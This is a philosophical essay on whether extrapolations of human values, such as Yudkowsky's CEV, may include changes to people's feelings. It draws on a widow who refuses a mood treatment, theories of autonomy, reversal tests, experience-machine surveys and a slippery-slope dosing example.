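| Prior wish | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Higher-order fit | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| History | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

No row reads yes, no, yes.

### Learning and conditioning

The information test comes from full-information accounts of well-being, on which what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, including what each option would be like. The philosopher David Enoch objects that such theories can't explain why the person needs the facts. If the reading on a watch *made* it a certain time, nobody would have a reason to change the battery. Likewise, if people's desires make things good, it is unclear why anyone should improve the desires first. Sobel replies that the information ensures that a person's desire is for the option as it really is. He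 compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the person cleanses their palate between flavors and is equally hungry for each.

Martin's recovery doesn't count by this test, because the drug taught him nothing about gardens. That seems like the wrong result. Colin's addiction doesn't count either. He has learned what heroin feels like, but his craving goes beyond that knowledge, since people can go on craving a drug they no longer enjoy.

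Ruth's entry is disputed because her first slice both informed and rewarded her. Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, describes a traveler, Lonnie, who learns in much the same way. Lonnie feels wretched and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. After drinking some, he sees a sign for 7-Up, buys it because it is familiar, and drinks several bottles. By morning he feels much better. After getting sick on more trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why.

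Railton thinks people learn much of what is good for them this way, through trial, error and association. If that counts as getting information, some of Colin's conditioning may count too, since heroin also rewarded him. If it doesn't, the test excludes a large part of ordinary learning. Railton can say that Lonnie's new desire matches his bodily needs and Colin's doesn't, but then we are judging the change by whether it was good for the person.

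Even plain facts can weaken a feeling. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appall him. Velleman thinks the procedure might well extinguish that aversion. If it did, the reason might be that the professor understood Los Angeles better, or only that he had got used to the idea.

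The content test is meant to catch methods that could have persuaded a person of anything. A hypnotist who made Ruth want pineapple could have made her want turnips just as easily. Tasting pineapple passes the test, because tasting chalk wouldn't have made her want chalk.

Whether an extrapolation may include Martin's change is disputed, because his drug would have revived an interest in fishing as readily as one in gardening. But his own tastes decided which interest came back, so the drug didn't give him an arbitrary desire. For Colin, the answer depends on how broadly we describe the process. Heroin produces a craving specifically for heroin, which seems to favor including his change. But nicotine and slot machines produce their own cravings, apparently through some of the same reward systems, and those systems can attach a person to many different things.

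The content test also gives odd results in other cases. A boy who loves his family would probably have loved another family just as much if he had grown up in it, but nobody thinks this makes his love brainwashing. A cult's recruiting talk, on the other hand, may work on lonely people because of its content. The test makes most sense for beliefs, because a method that could convince someone of anything doesn't track the truth. But theories that define value by extrapolation don't assume a separate truth about value for the method to track.

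### What the person wanted

Yudkowsky relies on the prior-wish test when he extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, since Fred already hopes to lose it. The test clearly excludes Colin's addiction, because he wanted to know what heroin was like but had no wish to depend on it.

Martin's case is harder to classify. When he took the drug, he said that nothing was worth doing, which presumably included getting better. His sister may believe that underneath he wanted to be well, and she may be right, but she can't show it by pointing to what he would say without his depression, because that would assume that the well Martin speaks for the ill one.

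Ruth had no wish for pineapple, so a strict version of the test excludes her discovery, along with every other pleasant surprise. A looser version could count a general wish to find out what she likes. But general wishes cover many possible changes, and someone who wishes to be happier has not obviously agreed to lose their grief, their ambition or their religion.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wants some other desire to govern what he does. The craving moves him against his own will. Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it weakened. Frankfurt's theory of autonomy, or self-government, is structural because it is based on how a person's desires fit together, not on where they came from.

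Martin and Ruth pass the test easily. Once Martin is well, he is glad to want to garden, and Ruth doesn't mind liking fruit. Colin's case is disputed because the result depends on which kind of addict he is. As described, he is a willing addict, so the test admits his addiction. This doesn't count against Frankfurt's account, because he was explaining what makes a person's will their own, not which changes are good for people. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use his idea to decide which changes an extrapolation may include.

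A stricter version might require more than approval. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) discusses theories on which a person's life goes well when they realize their values. On these theories, an urge to knock down icicles or a compulsion to wash one's hands doesn't count as a value. To value something, a person must have a lasting positive attitude toward it, let that attitude guide their decisions, and regard it as representing who they are and want to be. Someone who has been a contented addict for twenty years might meet all these conditions.

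Raibley adds the condition that people's values should cohere with their fixed drives and built-in emotional responses, which might exclude Colin if heroin leaves him ill and anxious. But this condition is less useful when the treatment changes the emotional responses. The widow would meet it both now, because her wish to grieve coheres with her grief, and after treatment, because her contentment would cohere with her altered emotions.

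One could instead compare Colin's craving with the higher-order desires he had before he tried heroin. This test excludes the addiction, but it is close to asking what he wanted beforehand. The same test might exclude Martin's recovery, because a severely depressed man may think he deserves to be miserable and shouldn't want anything else.

### The history of a desire

Historical theories of autonomy hold that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how it originated. Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), imagines two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed for herself. Beth is less driven, until a dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth's desires now fit together as well as Ann's do, so a structural theory has to treat the two women alike. Mele thinks Beth is less autonomous because the brainwashing bypassed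 her capacities for controlling her mental life.

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) proposes that, roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. Christman also requires that nothing was impairing their self-reflection and that they were minimally rational and not deceiving themselves. The history test in the table is a simplified version of this test.

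Ruth passes, since trying a slice of fruit at a party is a harmless way to acquire a taste. Martin passes if, like many people who recover, he doesn't mind that a drug helped bring back his interest in the garden. Colin knows exactly how his craving arose and doesn't mind either. Christman's extra conditions could still exclude Colin, because heroin may impair his reflection. This is plausible when he is high or in withdrawal. It is less clear when he is calm between doses, can discuss the risks sensibly and still says he has no regrets, so his entry is disputed as well.

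The difficulty is worse for the widow's twin, whom the hospital treated by mistake. She can read her file and learn how she lost her wish to grieve, and she will probably call it a lucky accident. Had she been told all this a week earlier, before the treatment, she would have rejected the new desires at once. To use the test, we must decide which reaction to count. We should count the earlier one if the treatment corrupted her judgment and the later one if it cured her of a prejudice, but the test was supposed to tell us which of these the treatment had done.

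Christman's conditions don't settle this. The treated sister remembers her husband, reasons as well as she ever did, and hides nothing from herself. She has lost only her grief and her wish for it. Calling that loss an impairment of her self-reflection assumes that a person needs grief to judge grief properly, and denying it assumes the opposite. Either way, applying the test requires a prior opinion about her affective make-up, as in the third premise of the circle.

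Mele's criterion avoids some of this because it depends on whether a process bypassed a person's capacities for control, not on anybody's reaction. The hospital's mistake plainly bypassed the woman's capacities. But an antidepressant also bypasses Martin's, since he didn't reason his way out of depression. Mele makes an exception when the person arranged the bypassing, but then Martin's case again depends on whether he really wanted to recover. CEV needs a similar exception, because an AI that models Fred with less hatred has reduced the hatred directly, and Fred's only part was hoping to lose it.

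### Information that has to be felt

The hardest objection to relying on information is that some information may be available only to a person who can feel it. If so, giving people all the information would already involve changing their feelings.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices such as whether to live a secular or a religious life. She asks how we can compare the loves, hates, pleasures and pains we would have "as the different persons we would become". Norlin (1995), in a review under the same title, explains Rosati's argument using the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. To fully understand how this makes her friends feel, an ideally informed version of the woman would have to empathize with them. If the woman lacks empathy, fully informing her means giving her a new emotional capacity.

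This creates two problems. The woman may have no reason to care what her empathetic counterpart wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie to please an imaginary self who is obsessed with it. The counterpart may also be unable to compare the lives. A person can easily choose between licorice and peach ice cream because eating either leaves their tastes unchanged. But a life of sympathetic attention to others develops a sensibility that a life of determined obtuseness suppresses, and a person normally needs the right sensibility to appreciate either life. According to Norlin, Rosati thinks that someone who could fully appreciate both would be so chameleon-like that they would have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

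Sobel had raised a related worry a year earlier. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes him as saying that the limitations that full information removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do.

If the objection is right, it undermines the first row of the table. Martin may remember that he used to like gardening, but if depression has taken away his capacity for pleasure, he may be unable to grasp what enjoying an afternoon in the garden would be like. To inform him fully, we would have to lift the depression, so the information test would require the recovery it seemed to exclude. It might even require a spell of addiction, since someone who has never craved heroin arguably doesn't know what the craving is like. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to feel an addict's desire for a drug, without wanting to take it, so that he can understand his patients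 better. If every change that helps a person understand something counts as information, the test can't distinguish learning from directly altering how the person feels.

One possible fix is to make the changes temporary. The person feels what each life is like, goes back to normal, and then chooses. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model of this kind from Sobel's 1994 paper. The idealized person lives one life after another, forgetting each before starting the next so that it doesn't affect how they experience the others. At the end, they regain all the memories. Sobel objected that suddenly recalling a life may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the person insane.

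A defender can stipulate that the person stays sane, but "back to normal" is harder to define when the choice is about feelings. Sobel's ice cream test works because the tasters can agree to arrive with clean palates and the same appetite. The widow's choice is more like deciding how much appetite to have. Her answer will probably depend on whether she chooses before or after her grief returns, so whoever designs the procedure has to specify what mood she is in when it ends.

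Others deny that the person needs to feel anything new. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong summary of the debate by the writer gwern, Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 dissertation that knowing facts about a life is enough to assess it, and that knowing what it is like adds nothing important. An adviser could then know how long Colin's high lasts, how intense it is and how he will rate it, without having felt it. The information test would then still work in many cases. But the widow already knows how highly she will rate her new life, and that hasn't settled her choice.

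Norlin suggests asking only for the information that a person is capable of having. This avoids relying on an impossible adviser, and it may be enough for ordinary choices. But it doesn't keep affect out of the extrapolation, because changing people's emotional capacities changes what they can understand. A person who had never felt better than +10 on Pearce's illustrative scale might be incapable of understanding life at +90 and would have to judge the proposal without that understanding, whereas someone already living at +90 could draw on it.

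Part of Rosati's case depends on internalism about a person's good, roughly the view that something can be good in itself for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) argues that none of her five arguments for this view succeeds. If Sarch is right, empathy might be good for the tactless woman even if she could never come to care about it. We would still need a way to find out whether it is, and comparing the two lives would remain difficult.

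### An adviser who does not take over

In an essay first published in 1986, Railton gives a better reply, which doesn't ask people to become their idealized selves. He calls the actual person A and imagines A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's situation, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

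This distinction matters even in simple cases. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* mentions a person who wants to see a movie. A fully informed version of him would not want to look up the showtimes, because he would already know them, but he would advise the actual person to look them up. Lonnie's adviser likewise knows how unpleasant Lonnie will find clear liquids and whether Lonnie can learn to like them. The adviser recommends them because Lonnie is dehydrated, whatever the adviser would choose to drink himself.

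The reply deals well with Colin. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who refers to himself as Eliezer, says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea. He doesn't want an AI to treat the strength of that imagined craving as a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer a procedure in which his present values judge the future experience, including how much satisfying a new desire matters. An adviser can then know all about the craving without sharing it, so the procedure can exclude the addiction without excluding information about it.

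It also weakens Rosati's objection. The empathetic adviser can tell the tactless woman that she will lose her friends if she carries on. She may already care about that, so he needn't ask her to value empathy for its own sake.

But the adviser needs wants of his own to prefer that A want one thing rather than another, and by the second premise of the circle, those wants may depend on how he feels. Suppose we construct one adviser from the widow as she is today and another from the widow as she would be after treatment. We give both complete information and ask each what she would want to want if she were the woman in the doctor's office. The grieving adviser would probably say that she should keep her grief, and the contented one that she should let it go. They would disagree even though both have the facts right and neither is asking the widow to become her.

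The commenter's suggestion to use only the widow's present values would give a definite answer, but it amounts to extrapolating once with feelings held fixed, so it has the same drawbacks.

Railton could answer that facts about a person, rather than the adviser's wants, make something good for that person. He says the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear drinks good for him and explain what his adviser would want. This is convincing for Lonnie because any sensible adviser, cheerful or gloomy, would tell him to treat his dehydration. But the facts about the widow include both her attachment to her grief and her capacity to live happily without it. They explain each adviser's advice but don't show which adviser to consult.

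The debate over another of Sobel's objections has the same problem. Sobel worried that an adviser used to a vastly better existence might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might despair of their own life after a disabling accident. The commenter who calls himself Eliezer attributes this to the human habit of judging outcomes as gains and losses, in which a loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. An adviser who compared the outcomes themselves would not see an ordinary life as a terrible loss.

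Another commenter on the post thinks that raising the person to the adviser's own level is a more obvious recommendation than death. That may be good advice if the adviser is merely wiser than the person. But if the adviser is also much happier, and the question is whether people should be made that happy, the recommendation reflects the mood the designers chose to give the adviser.

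## Whether the original person's refusal should be final

A simpler rule would give the original self a veto, which avoids having to choose an adviser's mood. The widow has refused the treatment, so nobody gives it to her, whatever an extrapolated version of her might recommend. Competent patients already have this veto in ordinary medicine. But extrapolation is meant to look past what people ask for when they are mistaken, as Fred is when he asks for box A. Anyone who accepts extrapolation therefore needs a reason to treat the widow's refusal as final.

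Yudkowsky treats a person's refusal as final between human beings. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating one another's volition and too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. These reasons may not apply to an AI that predicts Fred far better than his friends can. Under CEV, Fred's current decision would count for something, but a prediction that he will later be horrified by it could outweigh it.

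### Reasons for a veto

Extrapolation is supposed to find out what particular people want. If the widow and her treated self disagree about grief, her treated self seems like the wrong person to ask what the widow values. Yudkowsky jokes that someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, read his wishes from the waving leaves, and call that an extrapolation, though Fred would object. The treated widow is much more like the original than a plant is like Fred, but a defender of the veto can say that, on the subject of grief, the drug has replaced her with someone else. However, a widow who had thought about grief for ten years would have changed too. The defender has to explain why the widow who reflected may speak for the original when the treated widow may not, and none of the five tests for acceptable changes reliably distinguishes the two.

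A veto also guards against rigged results. Suppose a company wants the widow to agree to sell her house for very little. It finds a mood in which she wouldn't care about the house, puts her in that mood, and asks. With enough control over her feelings, the company could get her to agree to almost anything, so we couldn't learn from her agreement what she had wanted. If she has a veto, the company must ask her before it changes her feelings. This argument is strongest against a technology that can attach any feeling to anything. It is weaker against a drug that only lifts mood, because the drug could produce only the answers that happier people tend to give, and some of those answers may be right.

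The treatment might also cause a loss that nobody would notice afterward. Most harms leave someone who can complain. If a town closes its library, for example, people who miss it can protest and perhaps get it reopened. The treated widow would have no complaint, so if the treatment is a mistake, she can object only beforehand.

This is a good reason to listen to her objection, but it doesn't show that she is right. Two hundred years ago, many gentlemen thought a man who let an insult pass without a duel had no honor. Hardly anyone now misses that sense of honor.

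### 1800 and 2000

Yudkowsky raises the case against a veto while discussing whether programmers should look at the extrapolated outcome before letting an AI act on it. He asks, "But should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had imposed a view about black people on every state. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and they might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. Yudkowsky concludes that something about humanity's far future is guaranteed to horrify us, *because* things will get better.

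Horror is a poor guide to whether a future is good or bad, because a better future could horrify us and a worse one would too.

The comparison counts heavily against letting people's first reactions decide, but less against a refusal that survives reflection. Many people in 1800 had false beliefs about race. With more knowledge and a long argument, they might have changed their minds about interracial marriage without anyone adjusting their moods, whereas the widow has no false belief to correct.

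The widow's refusal also covers only her own mind, whereas a man in 1800 who objected to interracial marriage wanted to decide how other people would live, long after his death. We can deny him any say over how people live in 2000 and still let her refuse. A plan to raise the set-points of everyone's descendants is closer to the man's case, because the people who would refuse it are not the ones who would live with the result.

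### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considers one possible safeguard, a Last Judge chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and approve or reject it with a single bit. She could stop a catastrophe, but she couldn't design a future to her own taste or explain her decision. If she liked everything about a future except how briefly people mourned, she would still have to approve or reject all of it. If the programmers revised the plan after each rejection and asked her again, she would gradually gain the control that the single bit was meant to prevent.

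Yudkowsky did not commit to the idea of a Last Judge. He thought a finished theory of safe AI would show whether one was necessary, and that setting one up safely would be hard. His general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do.

In his example of what a judge might face, an AI follows the extrapolated wishes of each infant separately. A six-month-old has no wish to become an ordinary adult, so the infants might grow into something else entirely. The judge would see the bereaved parents, read sophisticated moral arguments for what had happened to their children, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI.

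Yudkowsky also imagines terrorists who are building such an AI and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. If they needed a Last Judge, he would advise them to put strong safeguards around the role, because he wouldn't want them to learn that everyone ends up an atheist and be tempted to interfere. Most readers will share his worry about that veto. Anyone who wants a veto for people with their own values has to consider how people they think are badly wrong would use it.

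When the outcome includes a higher set-point, the judge's verdict may depend on the judge's temperament, as the verdict of Railton's adviser may. The programmers might therefore get a different verdict if they chose someone cheerful rather than someone melancholy.

### Pearce's Neanderthals

Pearce worries more about what cautious people would prevent. He suspects that extrapolating the values of present humans would lock in mediocrity. He asks what the coherent extrapolated volition of Neanderthals, mice, or a community of people blind from birth would have been. The blind community has no visual concepts, so its members couldn't ask to see colors. As with his toddler, Pearce thinks our lack of interest in superhappiness mostly reflects our limits.

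The blind community might accept sight anyway, because they already want to find food and avoid falling off cliffs, and someone could explain that sight would help. Pearce can offer the widow similar benefits, such as sound sleep, and she wants those too. She refuses because of what the treatment would take away, which she fully understands. The analogy doesn't address this objection, because it only shows how people can fail to appreciate a gain.

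Extrapolation would also give the Neanderthals greater knowledge and intelligence. If that led them to want lives like ours, extrapolation would not have locked in anything mediocre. If they still preferred their own way of life, Pearce would need some standard for judging that choice a poor one.

Pearce does have such a standard, since he thinks bliss is valuable in itself, whatever anyone would choose. His position is consistent, but it rejects the first premise of the circle, so he is objecting to using people's wishes as the standard at all. His case is stronger against a veto by Neanderthals who had *not* been extrapolated, since they would be refusing something they knew nothing about.

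### The reversal test

Some refusals come from reluctance to change. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the way things are. The paper cites a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. The researchers offered both groups six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 percent of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6 percent chose the one the other group had.

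The reversal test has five steps.

1. Take something that varies along a scale and that a person thinks it would be bad to increase.
2. Ask whether it would also be bad to decrease it.
3. If the person says yes, they are claiming that its present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction would make things worse.
4. Usually only a few points on a long scale are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.
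5. The person should therefore explain why it is. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is intelligence, but they say the test also applies to proposals to improve emotional well-being. Suppose a woman's mood averages +1 on Pearce's illustrative scale and a man's averages +3. Each would refuse a treatment that raised their set-point by one point, and probably one that lowered it, since few people would want that. If the same level is best for everyone, they can't both be at it. Each may simply prefer what they are used to, as the electricity customers did.

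Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to justify keeping a trait as it is. Evolution might have already set the trait at its best level. This is unconvincing for mood, because natural selection favored having descendants, which is not the same as being happy. Making the change might be a burden, but the burden is temporary and the benefits last. The change might bring unforeseen harms, though it might also bring unforeseen benefits. Lastly, a radical change might replace the person it was supposed to help. Bostrom and Ord answer that growing up changes children profoundly, and people don't generally think this is bad for them.

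The argument from risk seems stronger for mood than for intelligence. Bostrom and Ord point out that more intelligent people would be better at noticing and fixing whatever had gone wrong. Happier people might be worse at it if little troubled them.

A second version, the double reversal test, addresses such objections together. The original example is a poison that reduces everyone's intelligence. In an equivalent example about mood, a pollutant lowers everyone's set-point by one point, and doctors offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises set-points by one point. Most people would accept the therapy because it keeps them as they were. Years later, the pollutant is about to disappear, which will leave everyone one point happier than before. If nobody should put the pollutant back to prevent this, Bostrom and Ord say, there is a strong case for the therapy even if there had never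 been a pollutant, because that judgment already takes account of the risks and drawbacks.

This test doesn't depend on people endorsing the change after it happens, because they answer while still in their old mood. It is less useful for a change as large as Pearce proposes. Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of disasters and remedies that ends with intelligence far above its present level. For mood, 17 rounds of five points each would take someone from +2 to +87. But from the second round on, the people answering would already have altered moods, so we wouldn't learn what the original people thought of +87. Bostrom and Ord also concede that their simpler test is less conclusive for large changes, since a long stretch of the scale is more likely to contain a local optimum than a short one. The tests provide a reasonable case for trying +3 but little support for +87.

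Bostrom and Ord's reversal tests are harder to apply to the widow. She would refuse a drug that deepened her grief as well as one that removed it, so she seems to be claiming that she has exactly the right amount. But she can say she expects her grief to fade and won't mind if she feels less of it next year. She objects to losing it through a drug that also removes her reasons for it. Bostrom and Ord set aside objections to how a change comes about and assess only whether its consequences are good.

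### Preferring what you have

In another experiment Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them trade one for the other. Because the gifts were assigned at random, about half of the students should have wanted to trade, but about 90 percent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord don't treat this as a clear case of bias, because the students may have become fond of their gifts, and fondness need not be irrational. They set such cases aside because they are interested in ethical judgments, which should do more than report a person's own likings.

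But extrapolation starts from what people like and care about. If a student has become fond of her mug, an accurate extrapolation of her values should include her wish to keep it. People are less willing to exchange what they value deeply than to exchange a mug. A father who wouldn't exchange his daughter for a cleverer or less clever child isn't making a mistake about the optimal level of intelligence in daughters. The widow's attachment to her grief may be like this. She can value it because it is hers and about her husband, without thinking it is best for widows in general.

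Someone could defend almost any habit in this way, so it helps to ask whether the person would keep the preference after learning about the bias. Suppose the widow learns about the electricity customers and tries the reversal test on herself. If she decides that she was only afraid of change and takes the drug, her refusal was the kind of mistake that "knowing more" should correct. If she still refuses, her attachment is probably one of her values. Used this way, the reversal test is part of a good extrapolation.

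### What people say when asked

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, ran four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. But the difference disappeared when advertisements described a drug as *enabling* the fundamental self rather than *enhancing* it.

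The economist Robin Hanson took the findings to mean that people don't want to improve the traits they identify with. *Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)*, a 2009 blog post, replies that refusing a pill is different from refusing the improvement. In the first of the four studies, people could say they would take a pill, wished to be better but wouldn't take a pill, or didn't wish to be better. Having no wish to be better explained only 25 percent of the reluctance, while fear of changing "who I fundamentally am" explained 40 percent. Some people who refuse a drug to improve their mood may therefore be objecting only to the drug. A later study, *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair* (2018), noted that nobody knew whether the pattern extended beyond drugs to methods such as brain stimulation.

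Other surveys use the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. You float in a tank while the machine gives you any experiences you like, and you believe they are real. Nozick expected most people to refuse it because they want more from life than pleasant experiences.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, challenged that explanation by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine by mistake and could either stay or return to their real lives. In the version that *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, anyone who stays will have their memory of the offer removed. He told some students that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were millionaires in Monaco.

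The philosopher Dan Weijers tried to keep the status quo from favoring either the machine or reality. He asked people to advise Boris, a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) used nearly the same story but made the two lives equally enjoyable. In two further surveys, reported in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked people in the United States whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine. He told one group that all their friends and family had already entered their own machines.

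| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or return to prison | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or return to wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Advise Boris, who enjoys the machine more | 82 | 54.5% |
| Advise Boris, who would enjoy both equally | 81 | Under 10% |
| Accept a permanent place | 140 | 42% |
| Accept a permanent place after friends and family have entered | 101 | 68% |

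De Brigard's results suggest that some people refuse the machine because they are averse to change. In a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he still attributes the refusals partly to status quo bias, along with risk aversion. The effect is easy to exaggerate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13 percent chose reality in the reversed case, but this figure comes from the version in which reality was a prison. Rowland adds that De Brigard's design introduces the opposite bias, because it makes the machine the status quo.

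Rowland's result suggests that status quo bias isn't the whole explanation. When the two lives offered equal pleasure, 73 of his 81 participants told Boris to choose reality. He thinks people value both pleasure and contact with reality, and will give up some reality for enough pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

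These machines replace a person's whole world, so none of them closely resembles a higher set-point. Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested something more similar, an experience pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 percent of their participants chose pleasure when offered a machine, but 53 percent did when offered the pill. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so they keep their contact with the world and with each other. They give up having feelings that fit the situation, which is close to what the widow wants to keep. Pearce's recalibrated people would keep some of that fit, because their moods would still rise and fall with events.

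### From survey answers to extrapolated values

Neither a slight majority for a pill nor a majority against a machine shows whether humanity's extrapolated wishes favor a higher set-point. Extrapolation is supposed to correct ignorance and haste, and these answers show plenty of both. In an earlier study by Weijers, 34 percent of the people who refused the machine had apparently ignored some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. The encyclopedia article reports a 2018 study by Löhr in which 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality misread or embellished the case, compared with 39 percent of other people. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next.

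The answers also change with details that shouldn't affect a settled value. If one verb in an advertisement can make people willing to enhance a trait they see as central to who they are, their earlier reluctance can't have been very firm. Participants also had little chance to form firmer views. Gizmodo's *If you could take a pill to improve your creativity* describes a survey by Cabrera and colleagues in which 1,408 people in Canada and the United States each read one short story about someone who used a pill to improve one trait, such as mood or attention. Yudkowsky calls a person's actual decision "ground zero", the point from which extrapolation starts, and an answer to a questionnaire is at most such a starting point.

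Mood may affect the answers too. In the first of Weijers's 2018 surveys, people who had felt more depressed during the past week were more likely to accept the machine. He warned that he hadn't corrected for the many traits he had tested, and the second survey didn't show this link. If the link is real, a survey of what people want done about their feelings partly measures how they felt that week, as the circle's second premise would predict.

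In the reversed surveys, many of De Brigard's students favored the machine once they imagined it as their present life, even though nobody had altered their feelings. Some of the widow's preference for staying as she is may be the same ordinary reluctance to change, and so may some of her treated self's refusal to go back. A careful extrapolation would remove that reluctance from both. They might then disagree less strongly, but the widow would still have her reasons for grieving, and her treated self would still not be moved by them.

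## Gradual drift and changes that cannot be undone

A veto protects the widow from receiving the whole treatment at once, but it may not protect her from receiving it in ten small doses. The first dose might do little more than help her sleep, and she could accept it without giving up anything she believes. When she considered the second dose, she would be slightly less attached to her grief than when she accepted the first. She could approve of every dose when she took it and still end up in a state she would have refused at the start.

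### The Gandhi pill

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a pill that would turn Gandhi into a murderer. Gandhi refuses it, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a weaker pill that would make him 1 percent less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts.

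After careful thought, the original Gandhi might decide that five pills are safe and a sixth is not. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth will have only 95 percent of the original reluctance to kill. He will care a little less about pacifism and won't much mind dropping to 90 percent. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is 5 percent more willing to kill than he is, they will keep taking pills until one of them is killing people.

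It would be odd to conclude that Gandhi should refuse even the first pill, since it would hardly change him and the money could save lives. Alexander suggests that he put up a fence somewhere on the slope, for example by swearing to stop at five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. After five pills, he would be only 95 percent Gandhi and would want to move the fence to 90 percent, so the plan works only if he can't.

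The same thing can happen without a pill. Alexander describes playing a computer game when he has work in the morning. At midnight he badly wants ten more minutes, and the lost sleep seems trivial, so he decides to stop at 12:10. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing at sunrise. He thinks slippery slopes exist wherever a policy affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. Treatments that alter feelings are an obvious candidate, because people's willingness to oppose the next treatment depends partly on how they feel.

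### Ten doses

Suppose each of the widow's doses adds one unit of happiness but weakens something she values apart from how it feels. We can call this remembrance. It includes rereading her husband's letters, visiting his grave and missing him in the evenings. The first dose costs her one unit of remembrance, the second costs two, and so on up to ten. At the start, she thinks a unit of remembrance is worth half a unit of happiness, so her weight on it is 0.5. Each dose then reduces that weight by a quarter. When she considers dose *k*, its cost to her is

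*k × 0.5 × 0.75ᵏ⁻¹*,

and she accepts if this is less than the one unit of happiness she will gain. All the numbers are invented.

| Dose | Her weight on remembrance | Units lost | Cost by her current weight | Running total by her original weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 2 | 0.75 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.281 | 3 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 4 | 0.84 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.158 | 5 | 0.79 | −2.5 |
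| 6 | 0.119 | 6 | 0.71 | −4.5 |
| 7 | 0.089 | 7 | 0.62 | −7 |
| 8 | 0.067 | 8 | 0.53 | −10 |
| 9 | 0.050 | 9 | 0.45 | −13.5 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 10 | 0.38 | −17.5 |

By her current weight, the loss from each dose never counts for more than about 0.84, so she accepts all ten. In total she gains 10 units of happiness and loses 55 units of remembrance. By her original weight that loss counts for 27.5, so she would have refused the ten doses as a package. By her final weight, about 0.028, it counts for only about 1.5, and she thinks the trade was a very good one.

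The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the doses change her weight on remembrance. If that weight stayed at 0.5, she would be indifferent about the second dose and refuse the third. The weight also has to start low enough and fall quickly enough. If she had started with a weight above about 0.59, she would not have taken the third dose. If each dose reduced the weight by a fifth instead of a quarter, she would lose about 1.02 from the fourth dose, so she would stop after three. Later doses must also take away more remembrance than earlier ones. If every dose took away one unit, even her original self would approve of the whole series, because she would gain 10 and lose 5.

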